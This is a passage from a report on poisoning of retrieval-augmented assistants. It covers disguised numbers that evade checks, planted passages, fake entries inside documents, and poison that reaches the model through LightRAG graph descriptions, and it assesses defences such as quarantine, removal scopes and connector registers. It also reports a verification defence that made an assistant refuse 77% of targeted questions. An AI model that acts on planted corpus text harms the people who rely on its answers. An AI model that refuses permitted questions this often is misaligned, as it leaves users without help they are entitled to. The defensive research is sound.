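Attackers who knew about the number check did better. Patil tried seven ways of disguising a number in 139 tests, and 43 of the attempts (31%) got past the software. The successful attempts wrote numbers as words, abbreviated them or expressed them as percentages of another figure. Each time, the software failed to recognise the number and so never made the comparison. Patil argues that a model is also less likely to repeat a number in such a form. This is plausible, but the largest test of it used a model with only 1.1 billion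 parameters and did not include the disguised numbers.

For the manufacturer, the check would probably catch a vendor manual that gives a pump's limit as 16 bar when two other documents give 10. It would also flag a genuine increase, because the first document with the new limit would differ from all the older ones. RAGShield reduces this problem with a calendar of expected changes, such as the yearly update of tax thresholds, but pump ratings don't change on a fixed date.

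### A checksum list for building regulations

The same difficulty with genuine changes appears in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, November 2026), a master's thesis that tested a checksum list on an assistant for UK building guidance. The corpus had 850 chunks from two official volumes.

The assistant used LightRAG, an open-source system that stores chunks and builds a knowledge graph. During indexing, a language model reads each chunk, picks out the things it mentions and how they are related, and writes short descriptions of them. When a user asks a question, the system puts both chunks and descriptions into the prompt.

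In the main test of the defence, the corpus contained up to five planted passages for each of 72 questions, and the assistant answered each question three times. The defence gave a trust score of 2 to chunks from files on the checksum list and −1 to planted chunks, so the planted chunks ranked too low to reach the model.

Without a defence, 15.7% of the 216 answers gave the attacker's value instead of the true one, and 42.1% were correct. With the checksum list, 2.3% gave the attacker's value and 85.6% were correct, and the assistant did not refuse any questions. In one defended run, none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from the 360 planted documents.

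Another defence in the thesis checked each sentence of an answer against the cited evidence and withheld answers it couldn't confirm. Together with the checksum list, it reduced the attack's success rate to zero. But the assistant refused 77% of the targeted questions, and its accuracy on other questions fell from 90% to 32%. A success rate of zero is therefore not very informative unless researchers also report how often the assistant refused to answer.

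The checksum list alone left five successful attacks among the 216 answers, and none of those five answers cited a planted chunk. To find out how the false text had reached the model, the researcher recorded the full prompts for two questions with the same pattern in a later run. In all six recordings, the false claim was in the graph descriptions and not in the chunks. LightRAG had written these descriptions during indexing, before the checksum filter took effect. Each description can combine text from several documents and has no record of which ones, so the filter could not remove them.

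Text from a genuine document also got past the filter through the graph descriptions. The researcher indexed a real 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance without adding it to the checksum list, and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the list and three when it was not in the corpus. The filter kept the amendment's chunks from the model, but the graph descriptions passed on its wording for 14 of the 16 questions the researcher could check.

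The filter hardly affected the answers about the amendment only because it let through some content from unlisted documents. If it had blocked all of that content, the assistant would probably have answered about three of the 20 questions correctly. A checksum list can't distinguish a genuine amendment from a planted one, because neither is on the list until somebody adds it.

The assistant couldn't tell them apart either. In a separate test without the defence, the researcher planted three invented amendment notices. All 18 answers presented the false value as current. Many also mentioned the true value as the older rule, so the automatic scoring marked those answers as correct.

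The thesis recommends checking documents before indexing, so that the system never writes descriptions from unapproved text. This doesn't protect against someone who can edit the graph directly. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) found that models almost always accepted an altered graph record that already had a legitimate origin, and that read-only access blocked this attack.

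These results come from one system and one language model, and the same person wrote the questions and ran the analysis. The filter's small effect on accuracy for clean questions also depended on its settings. A variant that compared chunks with a different part of the graph reduced that accuracy by 32 percentage points.

### Quarantine and the visibility deadline

Someone still has to decide whether an unlisted document is genuine. Quarantine keeps new content out of retrieval until that check is complete. This prevents unchecked text from reaching users but also delays genuine updates.

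Xu and colleagues propose a compromise for systems that need new content immediately. The assistant can use a new item while the checks run, but only until a deadline. Each item is in one of four states.

| State | Can the assistant retrieve it? | How an item gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | Yes | It has just arrived |
| Trusted | Yes | It has passed checks on both source and content |
| Hidden | No | The deadline passed before the checks finished, or it failed them |
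| Revoked | No | Somebody found a problem after it had become trusted |

An item that passes its checks late goes straight from hidden to trusted, without a second provisional period. A result counts as on time only if the system records it before the deadline, so the verifier can't extend an item's visibility by reporting an earlier finish time.

The time for which users can retrieve an unchecked item has an upper limit:

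E_u ≤ T_p + δ_hide,

where E_u is the exposure of unchecked content, T_p the deadline, and δ_hide the enforcement delay, which is the time between the deadline and the moment when searches stop returning the item. With a deadline of one hour and an enforcement delay of one minute, an unchecked chunk is visible for at most 61 minutes. The manufacturer's assistant answers about 210 questions in that time. If one question in 10,000 triggers the chunk, the chance that anyone retrieves it before it disappears is about 2%.

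This limit holds only if the timer runs separately from the verifier. When Xu and colleagues made the timer wait in the same queue as the checks and created a backlog 50 times the normal load, unchecked items stayed visible for 50 times the deadline. With a separate timer, they stayed visible for about the length of the deadline.

The enforcement delay depends on how the system hides an item. In one design, software looks up each search result in a separate status record and discards hidden items, so hiding an item takes effect almost immediately. In the other, the database filters its index. Under two of the database's four consistency settings, hiding took up to about 0.43 seconds to take effect for 95% of items. That delay is negligible with a one-hour deadline but adds more than 40% to a one-second deadline.

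### Four policies compared

Xu and colleagues compared their design with three other policies on 600 posts from online discussion groups. They planted passages that each repeated one of eight target questions and added assertive filler, then kept asking those questions. They also slowed the verifier to create a backlog. The table shows median results from five runs with a one-second deadline.

| Policy | Poisoned retrievals under backlog | When genuine new content appears |
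|---|---|---|
| No control | 49 | At once |
| Check before visibility | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |
| Visible during checks, no deadline | 34 | At once |
| Visible during checks, with deadline | 7 | At once, but it may disappear for a while |

When the verifier fell behind, adding the deadline to the policy reduced poisoned retrievals by about four-fifths and cut the number of genuine results displaced by poison from 34 to 7. When the verifier kept up, the checks finished before the deadline, so there were three poisoned retrievals with or without it.

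A deadline shortens the time a poisoned passage is visible but doesn't make it less harmful during that time. Poisoned retrievals fell to 3 when Xu and colleagues changed the deadline to 0.3 seconds, and rose to 14 when they changed it to two seconds.

This protection also hid genuine content when the verifier had a backlog. Xu and colleagues tracked six genuine items in each run, and the system hid all six because the verifier had not checked them by the deadline. Five reappeared, typically after 5.3 seconds, and the sixth was still hidden when the test ended. These gaps could be much longer in a company where people do the checking. With a one-day deadline and a one-week review, a technician could find a new procedure on Monday, lose access to it on Tuesday and get it back the following Monday.

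Checking documents before they become visible seems better for the manufacturer. Its drive syncs nightly and its vendor sends an export quarterly, so a few more hours of delay would rarely matter. The deadline is more useful for a live feed, such as fault reports that technicians need within minutes. A company could use a deadline for urgent sources and full quarantine for the rest.

The researchers also asked questions that the planted passages did not target. The passages reached the top five for 12% to 38% of those on the same topic (one to three of eight in each run) and did not appear for any of the 40 on unrelated topics. For the typical same-topic question, the best planted passage scored 0.034 to 0.093 below the cutoff, so a small change in wording or in the competing documents could have raised it into the top five. A company that finds a planted passage should therefore check other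 questions on the same topic.

The test was very small. Its corpus was about 300 times smaller than the manufacturer's, and the delays lasted seconds. It measured retrieval, not the model's answers. A larger test used 100,000 embeddings on a single server, but more than 98% were artificial filler, and it measured search quality and speed. The relative order of the policies is likely to hold elsewhere, since it follows from how they work. The exact counts depend on the length of the backlog and how often people ask the targeted questions.

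### When the verifier is wrong

The comparison above assumes a verifier that is slow but never makes mistakes. Xu and colleagues then replaced it with a real detector, which checks each passage for repetition between its two halves and for unusual distances from neighbouring documents.

The detector caught 125 of 128 poisoned items from the attack it was designed for. It caught only 4 of 64 from another attack, which added natural-sounding text. It also wrongly refused 65 of 320 genuine items, or about 20%.

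Every quarantine policy depends on the detector's decisions. In a replay with 300 new items, the detector wrongly approved 38 poisoned ones. All 38 were still visible at the end under every policy that used the detector, including the one that checks items before anyone can see them. The deadline did not help, because it stops applying once an item is approved.

A few mistakes weakened the protection. In another test, the researchers made the otherwise perfect verifier approve one, two or three poisoned items, and the median number of poisoned retrievals rose from 7 to 9, 13 and 15, respectively.

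False refusals would be a serious problem for the manufacturer. If the detector wrongly refused 20% of the 20,000 chunks from the manufacturer's vendor, about 4,000 genuine chunks would stay hidden until somebody reviewed them. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, and the next export arrives after 13 weeks. Staff would be under pressure to approve chunks without reading them properly.

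The researchers present this detector as an illustration, not a product, so its error rates are weak evidence of how other detectors would perform. A better detector would make quarantine more useful, but none tested so far works well on all known attacks.

### Removal by source, batch or item

Poisoned documents that get into the index have to be removed later. In the design by Xu and colleagues, every chunk has a provenance record that includes its document, source, version and import batch. An operator can use these records to revoke a single item, a whole batch or everything from one source. Searches then stop returning the revoked chunks without an index rebuild. Revocation contains the poison, and the chunks can be physically deleted later.

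In their test, all three options removed all of the poison, but they differed in how much genuine content they removed with it.

| Scope of removal | Poison removed | Genuine content removed |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 100% | About 83% |
| Batch | 100% | About 43% |
| Item | 100% | 0% |

Removing single items did so well only because the researchers knew exactly which items were poisoned. A company that has just traced one wrong answer may know about only one of them. If the manufacturer finds one of the five poisoned chunks in the vendor's export and removes only that chunk, the other four stay in use. Removing the whole batch would eliminate all five, but also 19,995 genuine chunks, a tenth of its corpus.

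Better evidence allows a narrower removal. In the earlier example, a compromised vendor account wrote 400 of the chunks, so the manufacturer can remove those 400 and lose only 395 genuine ones. Removal by source is much more precise than removal by batch here, the reverse of their order in the table. This works only if the vendor's export identifies the account that wrote each document, not just the vendor.

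Xu and colleagues advise operators to use the narrowest scope that the evidence supports. Containing the whole batch first could leave technicians without correct pressure limits until reviewers clear the documents and they are restored, though this might still be a sensible approach. The loss of so many genuine documents is also a reason to replay the most important questions.

Revoked chunks that remain in the index can also leave a search with fewer than k results if they are discarded after the search, as permission filters can. The researchers tested this with 30% of a collection hidden. When they hid items at random and the database returned no spare results, searches found 70% of the chunks they should have. When they instead hid the items closest to the test questions, searches found only 38%. Requesting four times as many results fixed the problem in every case. Removing a whole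 batch about one type of pump would be closer to the second case, at least for questions about that pump.

When the database hid revoked items by filtering its own index, 29% to 48% of searches immediately after the update still returned them. No revoked items appeared in later searches when software checked a separate status record instead. An operator should rerun the triggering question before declaring the removal complete.

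### How removed text can return

A revoked chunk may stay in the database until the software physically deletes it, and backups and exports may keep it much longer. If the manufacturer removes a poisoned chunk in March and then restores a February backup after a server failure, the chunk comes back. It can also come back if the manufacturer rebuilds its index from the original files and the poisoned manual is still among them.

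Xu and colleagues say that a company must keep a record of each removal for as long as any copy of the text exists, and that its software must check these records whenever it restores or rebuilds the index. They did not test restoring or rebuilding, so there is no evidence of how reliably this works.

The record also needs enough detail for the software to recognise the text when it returns. A chunk's identifier or checksum may not be enough, because a rebuild with a different chunk length can change both. Recording the source document and its version would allow the software to exclude the whole file, though an attacker who uploads a slightly altered copy under another name would still get around this. The removal records also need protection from the restore, because if the company restores them from the same February backup, it loses the record of what it removed in March.

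In systems like LightRAG, hiding a poisoned chunk leaves in place the graph descriptions that the system wrote from it. These descriptions don't record which documents they came from, so an operator can't select them by source, batch or item. Until such systems keep these records, the safest remedy is probably to remove the document and rebuild the graph, which takes much longer than hiding a chunk.

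For all of their results, Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the deadlines, item states or provenance records. This is realistic for a guest who can only edit a shared folder, but much less so for an intruder with an administrator's account, who could mark a poisoned item as trusted or delete the record of its removal.

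## Rules and practice for governing connectors

Signatures, scanners and quarantine depend on decisions people have to make, such as which sources to connect and who may release a held document. Public bodies and professional groups have published advice on these decisions. Little of it is binding, and most of it covers documents in a retrieval corpus only briefly.

### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

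Ammann and colleagues name the EU AI Act among the laws that have drawn attention to the security of machine learning. The Act will require high-risk systems to withstand attacks such as data poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of training data. A hostile document in a retrieval corpus might instead fall under another attack the Act lists, inputs designed to make a model err. The manufacturer's support assistant would probably not count as high-risk, since that category covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety components of regulated products. For a company like this, most of the enforceable rules about imported documents are in its own contracts.

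Government guidance on the subject, including NIST's taxonomy of attacks, is voluntary. In August 2025, NIST proposed control overlays that would adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI uses such as a company assistant. The catalogue is mandatory for US federal systems but not for a private manufacturer. That year, the US agencies NSA and CISA and their foreign partners also published guidance on AI data security. It recommends tracking where data comes from and using checksums and digital signatures, though much of its discussion of poisoning concerns datasets collected from the web.

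RAND's *Data Provenance* recommends using checksums and signatures and comparing data across several sources. FS-ISAC's *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025), written for financial firms, recommends that firms keep an inventory of where their data comes from and require vendors to be transparent about how they store the firm's data. That transparency helps with confidentiality, but a company that imports a vendor's manuals also needs to know who can change them.

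### OWASP's lists

OWASP gives the most specific advice. In August, it published a new edition of its list of the ten biggest risks for applications that use language models (OWASP, 2026). "Vector and embedding weaknesses", the entry closest to this subject, fell from eighth to ninth place. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the entry's scope is unchanged.

In the 2025 version of the entry, OWASP advises companies to accept data only from trusted and verified sources, tag what they store, and keep tamper-proof logs of what the system retrieves. It also recommends reviewing the whole dataset when a company combines several sources. This advice is sensible, but it leaves companies with the hardest decision, which is which sources to trust. In the running example, the manufacturer's component vendor is a trusted supplier under contract, yet its export contains five poisoned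 chunks.

A separate OWASP list covers agents, which are assistants that can take actions. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises its entry on "memory and context poisoning", which includes poisoned RAG stores. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* lists defences for the same entry, including checks on every write to the store, provenance scores, and "decay", which gradually reduces the influence of unverified entries. Decay would work against a planted passage that is not retrieved until months later, but it would also demote an old, unverified manual that is still correct. Both companies sell products to defend against this kind of poisoning, and neither summary gives test results.

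OWASP also recognises that testing is behind, and its *GenAI Data Security Initiative* is looking for volunteers to build sets of clean and hostile documents for testing RAG poisoning detection.

### MITRE's catalogues

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its "RAG Poisoning" entry covers planted falsehoods as well as planted instructions. MITRE rates the technique "Demonstrated", one level below "Realized", its label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. This rating is consistent with the field reports, which contain no confirmed cases.

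Another entry, "False RAG Entry Injection", describes a fake document inside an ordinary one. When the system retrieves the ordinary document, the model mistakes part of it for a separate search result, possibly with a false title, author and date. MITRE warns that this bypasses monitoring tools and that nobody can delete the fake document directly. Staff who find a fake entry therefore have to remove the document that contains it. The assistant's software should also take the author and date in a citation from the provenance record, since those in the retrieved text may be false.

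MITRE recommends recording the source of each dataset and every change to it, but assigns this measure only to the early stages, when a team is choosing and preparing its data. A connector keeps adding data after launch, so the record has to continue for as long as the connector runs. For agents' memories, MITRE also recommends keeping known good versions and rolling back suspicious entries. Both measures would be just as useful for a retrieval corpus.

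MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, is less useful. It links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects each attack affects, such as files and accounts. Its *RAG Poisoning* page doesn't list any such objects yet, so readers can't use these links to find countermeasures for that attack.

### Adoption figures and incident counts

No public survey seems to cover whether companies keep a list of connectors or check bulk imports, and the closest figures measure other things.

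*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) cites Microsoft data showing that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active AI agents built with tools that need little or no programming. Microsoft sells such tools. The figure covers only very large companies and doesn't show what the agents read or whether anyone approved their sources.

OWASP's new ranking combines a vote by security practitioners, which counts for three-quarters of the result, with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the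 databases.

The low counts can't confirm Invicti's conclusion that the defences are working, because they would also be low if attacks were rare or victims didn't notice them. Vulnerability databases are also a poor place to look for poisoned documents, since they mostly record product flaws, and a false page in a private wiki isn't one.

Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data. If someone reported a planted falsehood, it could easily end up in this category.

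Practitioners' accounts give some evidence of what companies do. Schneider (2026) writes in *RAG security* that teams spend hours on checks of user input and then let documents through because "that's all internal data". He sells security assessments, and he doesn't say how many teams he has seen do this.

A survey of connector governance would need precise questions. A company might answer yes to "Do you have an AI inventory?" because it keeps a list of software licences. A more informative question would be "For what share of your connectors can you name every outsider who has permission to edit the source?"

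### A register of connectors

The manufacturer could start with a register that has one entry for every connector and every regular import. The entries below are invented but show the necessary detail.

| Field | Shared drive | Vendor export |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of technical documentation | Engineer responsible for the component |
| Who can write | 40 engineers, 12 contractors, 6 distributor guests | Vendor's documentation staff and their suppliers |
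| What the connector reads | Released manuals and service notes | Manuals for the parts the company uses |
| Trust level | External | External until reviewed |
| Schedule | Nightly | Quarterly |
| Check before use | Review of changes to safety values | Staged import |
| Units of removal | Document, version, author, folder | Document, version, account, batch |
| Next review | When outside access changes, or after six months | Before each contract renewal |

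The owner should understand the content well enough to judge whether it is true, and have the authority to turn off the connector without calling a meeting. The IT department can run the software, but it probably can't tell whether a pump's pressure limit is 10 or 16 bar. Each entry also needs a deputy, because owners go on holiday or leave the company.

The list of everyone and everything that can write to the source has to include sharing links, members of groups, and other software with write access, such as the Drift integration in the Salesloft breach. A list compiled by hand once a year will soon be out of date. A monthly export of the source's permissions would show new guests, and the owner could then decide whether they need to edit or only to read.

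Companies may already be reviewing who can read their files. According to John, Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot, and publishes a plan for cleaning it up. He quotes Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, who says permission systems relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees, but that effort doesn't deter software. Staff who are checking read permissions could also record edit permissions and remove unneeded folders from the connector's scope.

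Three trust levels are probably enough. "Approved" text is text whose current version a named employee has checked. "Internal" text comes from sources that only employees can edit, and "external" text comes from sources that people outside the company can edit or supply. A source takes the level of its least trusted writer, so the shared drive is external as long as the six guests can edit it, even though engineers write most of the files. The rest of the drive would become internal if the company moved the guests to a separate folder and limited its contractors to read-only access.

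The levels should affect what the assistant does. For a list of dangerous subjects, such as pressure limits and electrical isolation, it could answer only from approved text and otherwise refer the technician to an engineer. The list has to stay short, or the assistant will refuse too often to be useful, as happened when the sentence check was added to the building-regulations assistant.

Someone other than the requester needs to approve each new source. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying an assistant's standing instructions, and the same separation makes sense for its sources. It also advises companies to check connectors for passwords written into the code and to keep credentials in a dedicated store. The requester should explain which questions the new source will help answer, because a source that answers none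 gives the company no reason to take on the risk. Self-serve connectors need a standing rule because Microsoft enables them after seven days unless an administrator objects, so a longer review would finish too late.

Each entry should also record who starts a re-scan and which events require one. A parser upgrade affects every source, so a central owner should start the re-scan. If a vendor account is compromised, that falls to the owner of the vendor's import.

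For each answer, the logs should record the time, the asker's permissions, and each retrieved chunk's identifier, version, checksum, rank and score. MITRE recommends logging inputs and outputs, but that may not be enough if the log leaves out the retrieved text. At 5,000 questions a day and five chunks per question, the manufacturer would store 25,000 chunk references a day, or 2.25 million between vendor exports. At 200 bytes each, those references would take up only 450 megabytes. The company must also keep old versions of chunks, because the text can't be recovered from a checksum. Questions may include customers' names and other personal data, so the company must limit how long it keeps them and who may read them.

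### The vendor export from contract to retirement

The purchasing department can best obtain information about the vendor's documents before it signs the contract. It can require a signed list of checksums with every export, a record of which account last changed each document, and prompt notice if an intruder gets into the vendor's systems. The contract should also name a person who can confirm changes by telephone. Small customers may not get all of this from a large vendor. In that case, the manufacturer would have to treat the whole export as coming from one unknown writer, so any later removal would cover more documents.

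When the first export arrives, the company verifies the signature and loads all 4,000 documents into a staging copy of the index. Nobody has reviewed them, so this import will take the most work. At five minutes per document, a full review would take about 333 hours. The company would probably check documents on dangerous subjects by hand and rely on scanning and question replay for the rest, which would stay at the external level.

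Later exports are easier to review because most manuals don't change. Suppose 3,700 documents have the same checksum as last time, 250 have changed and 50 are new. Reviewing those 300 takes 25 hours, and a display that marks the changes would shorten that. The unchanged 3,700 still need to be scanned again when the company adopts a better detector.

If the reviewer sees, for example, that a pump's pressure limit has gone from 10 to 16 bar, the engineer who owns the import calls the vendor's contact at the telephone number in the contract. An email from the account that sent the export would prove little, since an intruder might control that account. If the vendor can't explain the change, the company keeps the document out of the index and asks for a list of everything else that account edited.

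The company can release the rest of the export without waiting for this answer. Software assigns a batch number, records each document's version and account, and copies the approved documents into the live index. The owner then reruns the dangerous questions, because the export may also have removed genuine documents.

If a technician reports a wrong answer two months later, the log shows which chunk was used, and the provenance record shows which account it came from. The owner can hide that account's documents the same day and restore the good ones after review.

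If the manufacturer changes suppliers, it should not delete all the old supplier's manuals when the contract ends, because customers will still have pumps containing the old component and their technicians will need the torque values for years. The contract should therefore let the manufacturer keep using the last approved edition. An employee then takes ownership of those manuals and marks them as applying only to older pumps.

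The feed should end with the contract. The company revokes the vendor's accounts and access tokens, stops the import, and removes price lists, warranty terms and anything it hasn't approved. It also looks for text derived from the removed documents, such as the graph descriptions in LightRAG, and records the removals so that a restored backup doesn't bring them back. It can then check whether the removal worked by asking the system a few questions that only the removed documents could answer. OWASP's *AI Data Security* page lists new guidance on data governance and lifecycle, which suggests that professional advice is beginning to cover this stage.

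### Tested controls and judgement

Researchers have tested parts of this scheme, but no experiment has tested the whole.

| Control | Basis |
|---|---|
| Register, owners and approval of new sources | Judgement |
| Fewer people with write access | Judgement for document sources; Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested read-only access to a graph |
| Narrow read scope | Judgement, based on how connectors work |
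| Trust levels | He tested a related filter on one assistant |
| Staged import | Xu and colleagues tested checks before visibility on 600 posts |
| Re-scans | Researchers have tested detectors but not schedules |
| Logs that link answers to chunks | Judgement; Zhang and colleagues tested tracing after a report |
| Removal by item, batch or source | Xu and colleagues tested it on a small collection |
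| Contract terms and supplier exit | Judgement |

A control can be good even if nobody has tested it. Removing a guest's edit rights clearly stops them from editing a file. An experiment could measure how often guests get those rights back, or whether owners still read the monthly list after a year. Laboratory tests on Wikipedia passages can't measure either, because both depend on how organisations behave.

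### The dispute over what to do first

Most experts recommend several layers of defence. They differ over which layer deserves the most money and attention.

Schneider strongly emphasises the point of entry and advises companies to "treat documents like code". *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) also includes input validation in its prioritised list of controls. The best argument for screening is that one check protects everyone who might later ask the triggering question. At this stage, the company also still has the original file, so it can look for hidden text and compare the document with the previous version.

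Ammann and colleagues also recommend validation, but they warn that it is difficult because people can express malicious content in so many ways. They assign the same seven measures to planted falsehoods and planted instructions, which probably overstates how much the defences have in common. For example, stricter system instructions may help a model ignore a hidden command, but they give it no reason to doubt a false pressure limit.

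Screening also delays good information. Suppose an export contains a correction that lowers a pump's limit from 10 to 8 bar, and 1 question in 10,000 depends on it. During a seven-day hold, the assistant would give the old limit about 3.5 times. Without screening, a poisoned chunk triggered by the same questions would be retrieved about 45 times before the next export. Assuming the review catches all poison and every wrong answer does equal harm, the hold would prevent more harm than it caused only if there were at least one poisoned chunk for about every 13 such corrections.

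In most exports, genuine corrections are surely far more common than that. The calculation leaves out the honest mistakes that a review would also catch, but it is a strong argument against holding every change for a week. The company could quickly check and release changes that tighten a safety limit, and hold those that relax it. An attacker could still cause a nuisance with a false strict limit, but this would be less likely to damage a pump.

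Another approach is to restrict who can write. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends access control for anything that reads from or writes to the vector database, where a RAG system stores its embeddings. The advantage of restricting access is that nobody has to recognise the poison. If each account had an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be

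1 − 0.995⁵⁸ ≈ 25%

for the 58 people who can edit the manufacturer's drive, and about 4% if only eight could. The 0.5% is invented, and real compromises often affect several accounts at once, but fewer accounts would still mean less risk.

Protecting the database doesn't restrict the people who write to its sources. Restricting who can edit a source can make it less accurate, since a wiki stays accurate partly because anyone who notices a mistake can fix it. If a technician has to ask one of eight editors to fix a typo, some errors will remain. Staff may also start keeping their own notes elsewhere, and somebody may later connect those to the assistant. A queue of suggested edits would preserve some of the benefit of open editing but give the editors more to review. A dishonest editor, or someone who steals an editor's account, could still plant anything, which follows from Patil's argument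 about valid signing keys.

OWASP's 2026 edition takes the third position, that attacks will sometimes succeed. Invicti quotes it as advising developers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to make sure nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also favours limiting what the surrounding system can do. The repeated discoveries in Copilot support this view.

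MITRE recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted data enters the prompt, and asking the user to confirm actions with serious consequences. But if a company treats every retrieved document as untrusted, the restriction will apply to almost every answer. Assigning trust levels to documents would let the company apply it more selectively. MITRE also notes that human approval takes time and suggests matching oversight to the consequences of each action. People who must confirm dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading what they approve.

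These limits do much less against planted falsehoods. A precaution against those would be outside the assistant, such as a rule that nobody sets a pump's pressure without checking the plate on its housing. Monitoring could also help. Schneider suggests looking for documents that the system retrieves only for a narrow range of questions, which he says is typical of poisoned documents. He gives no measurements, and a legitimate document, such as the manual for a discontinued valve, would probably show the same pattern.

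The best order therefore depends on what the assistant can do. If it reads outsiders' emails and can send messages or open web addresses, limiting those actions should come first, because the assistant could follow an instruction in an email and leak private data before anyone reviews the message. The manufacturer's assistant only answers questions, so the main danger is that it gives a false technical value. The company would probably gain most by stopping guests from editing the released manuals and having an engineer review every change to a safety limit.
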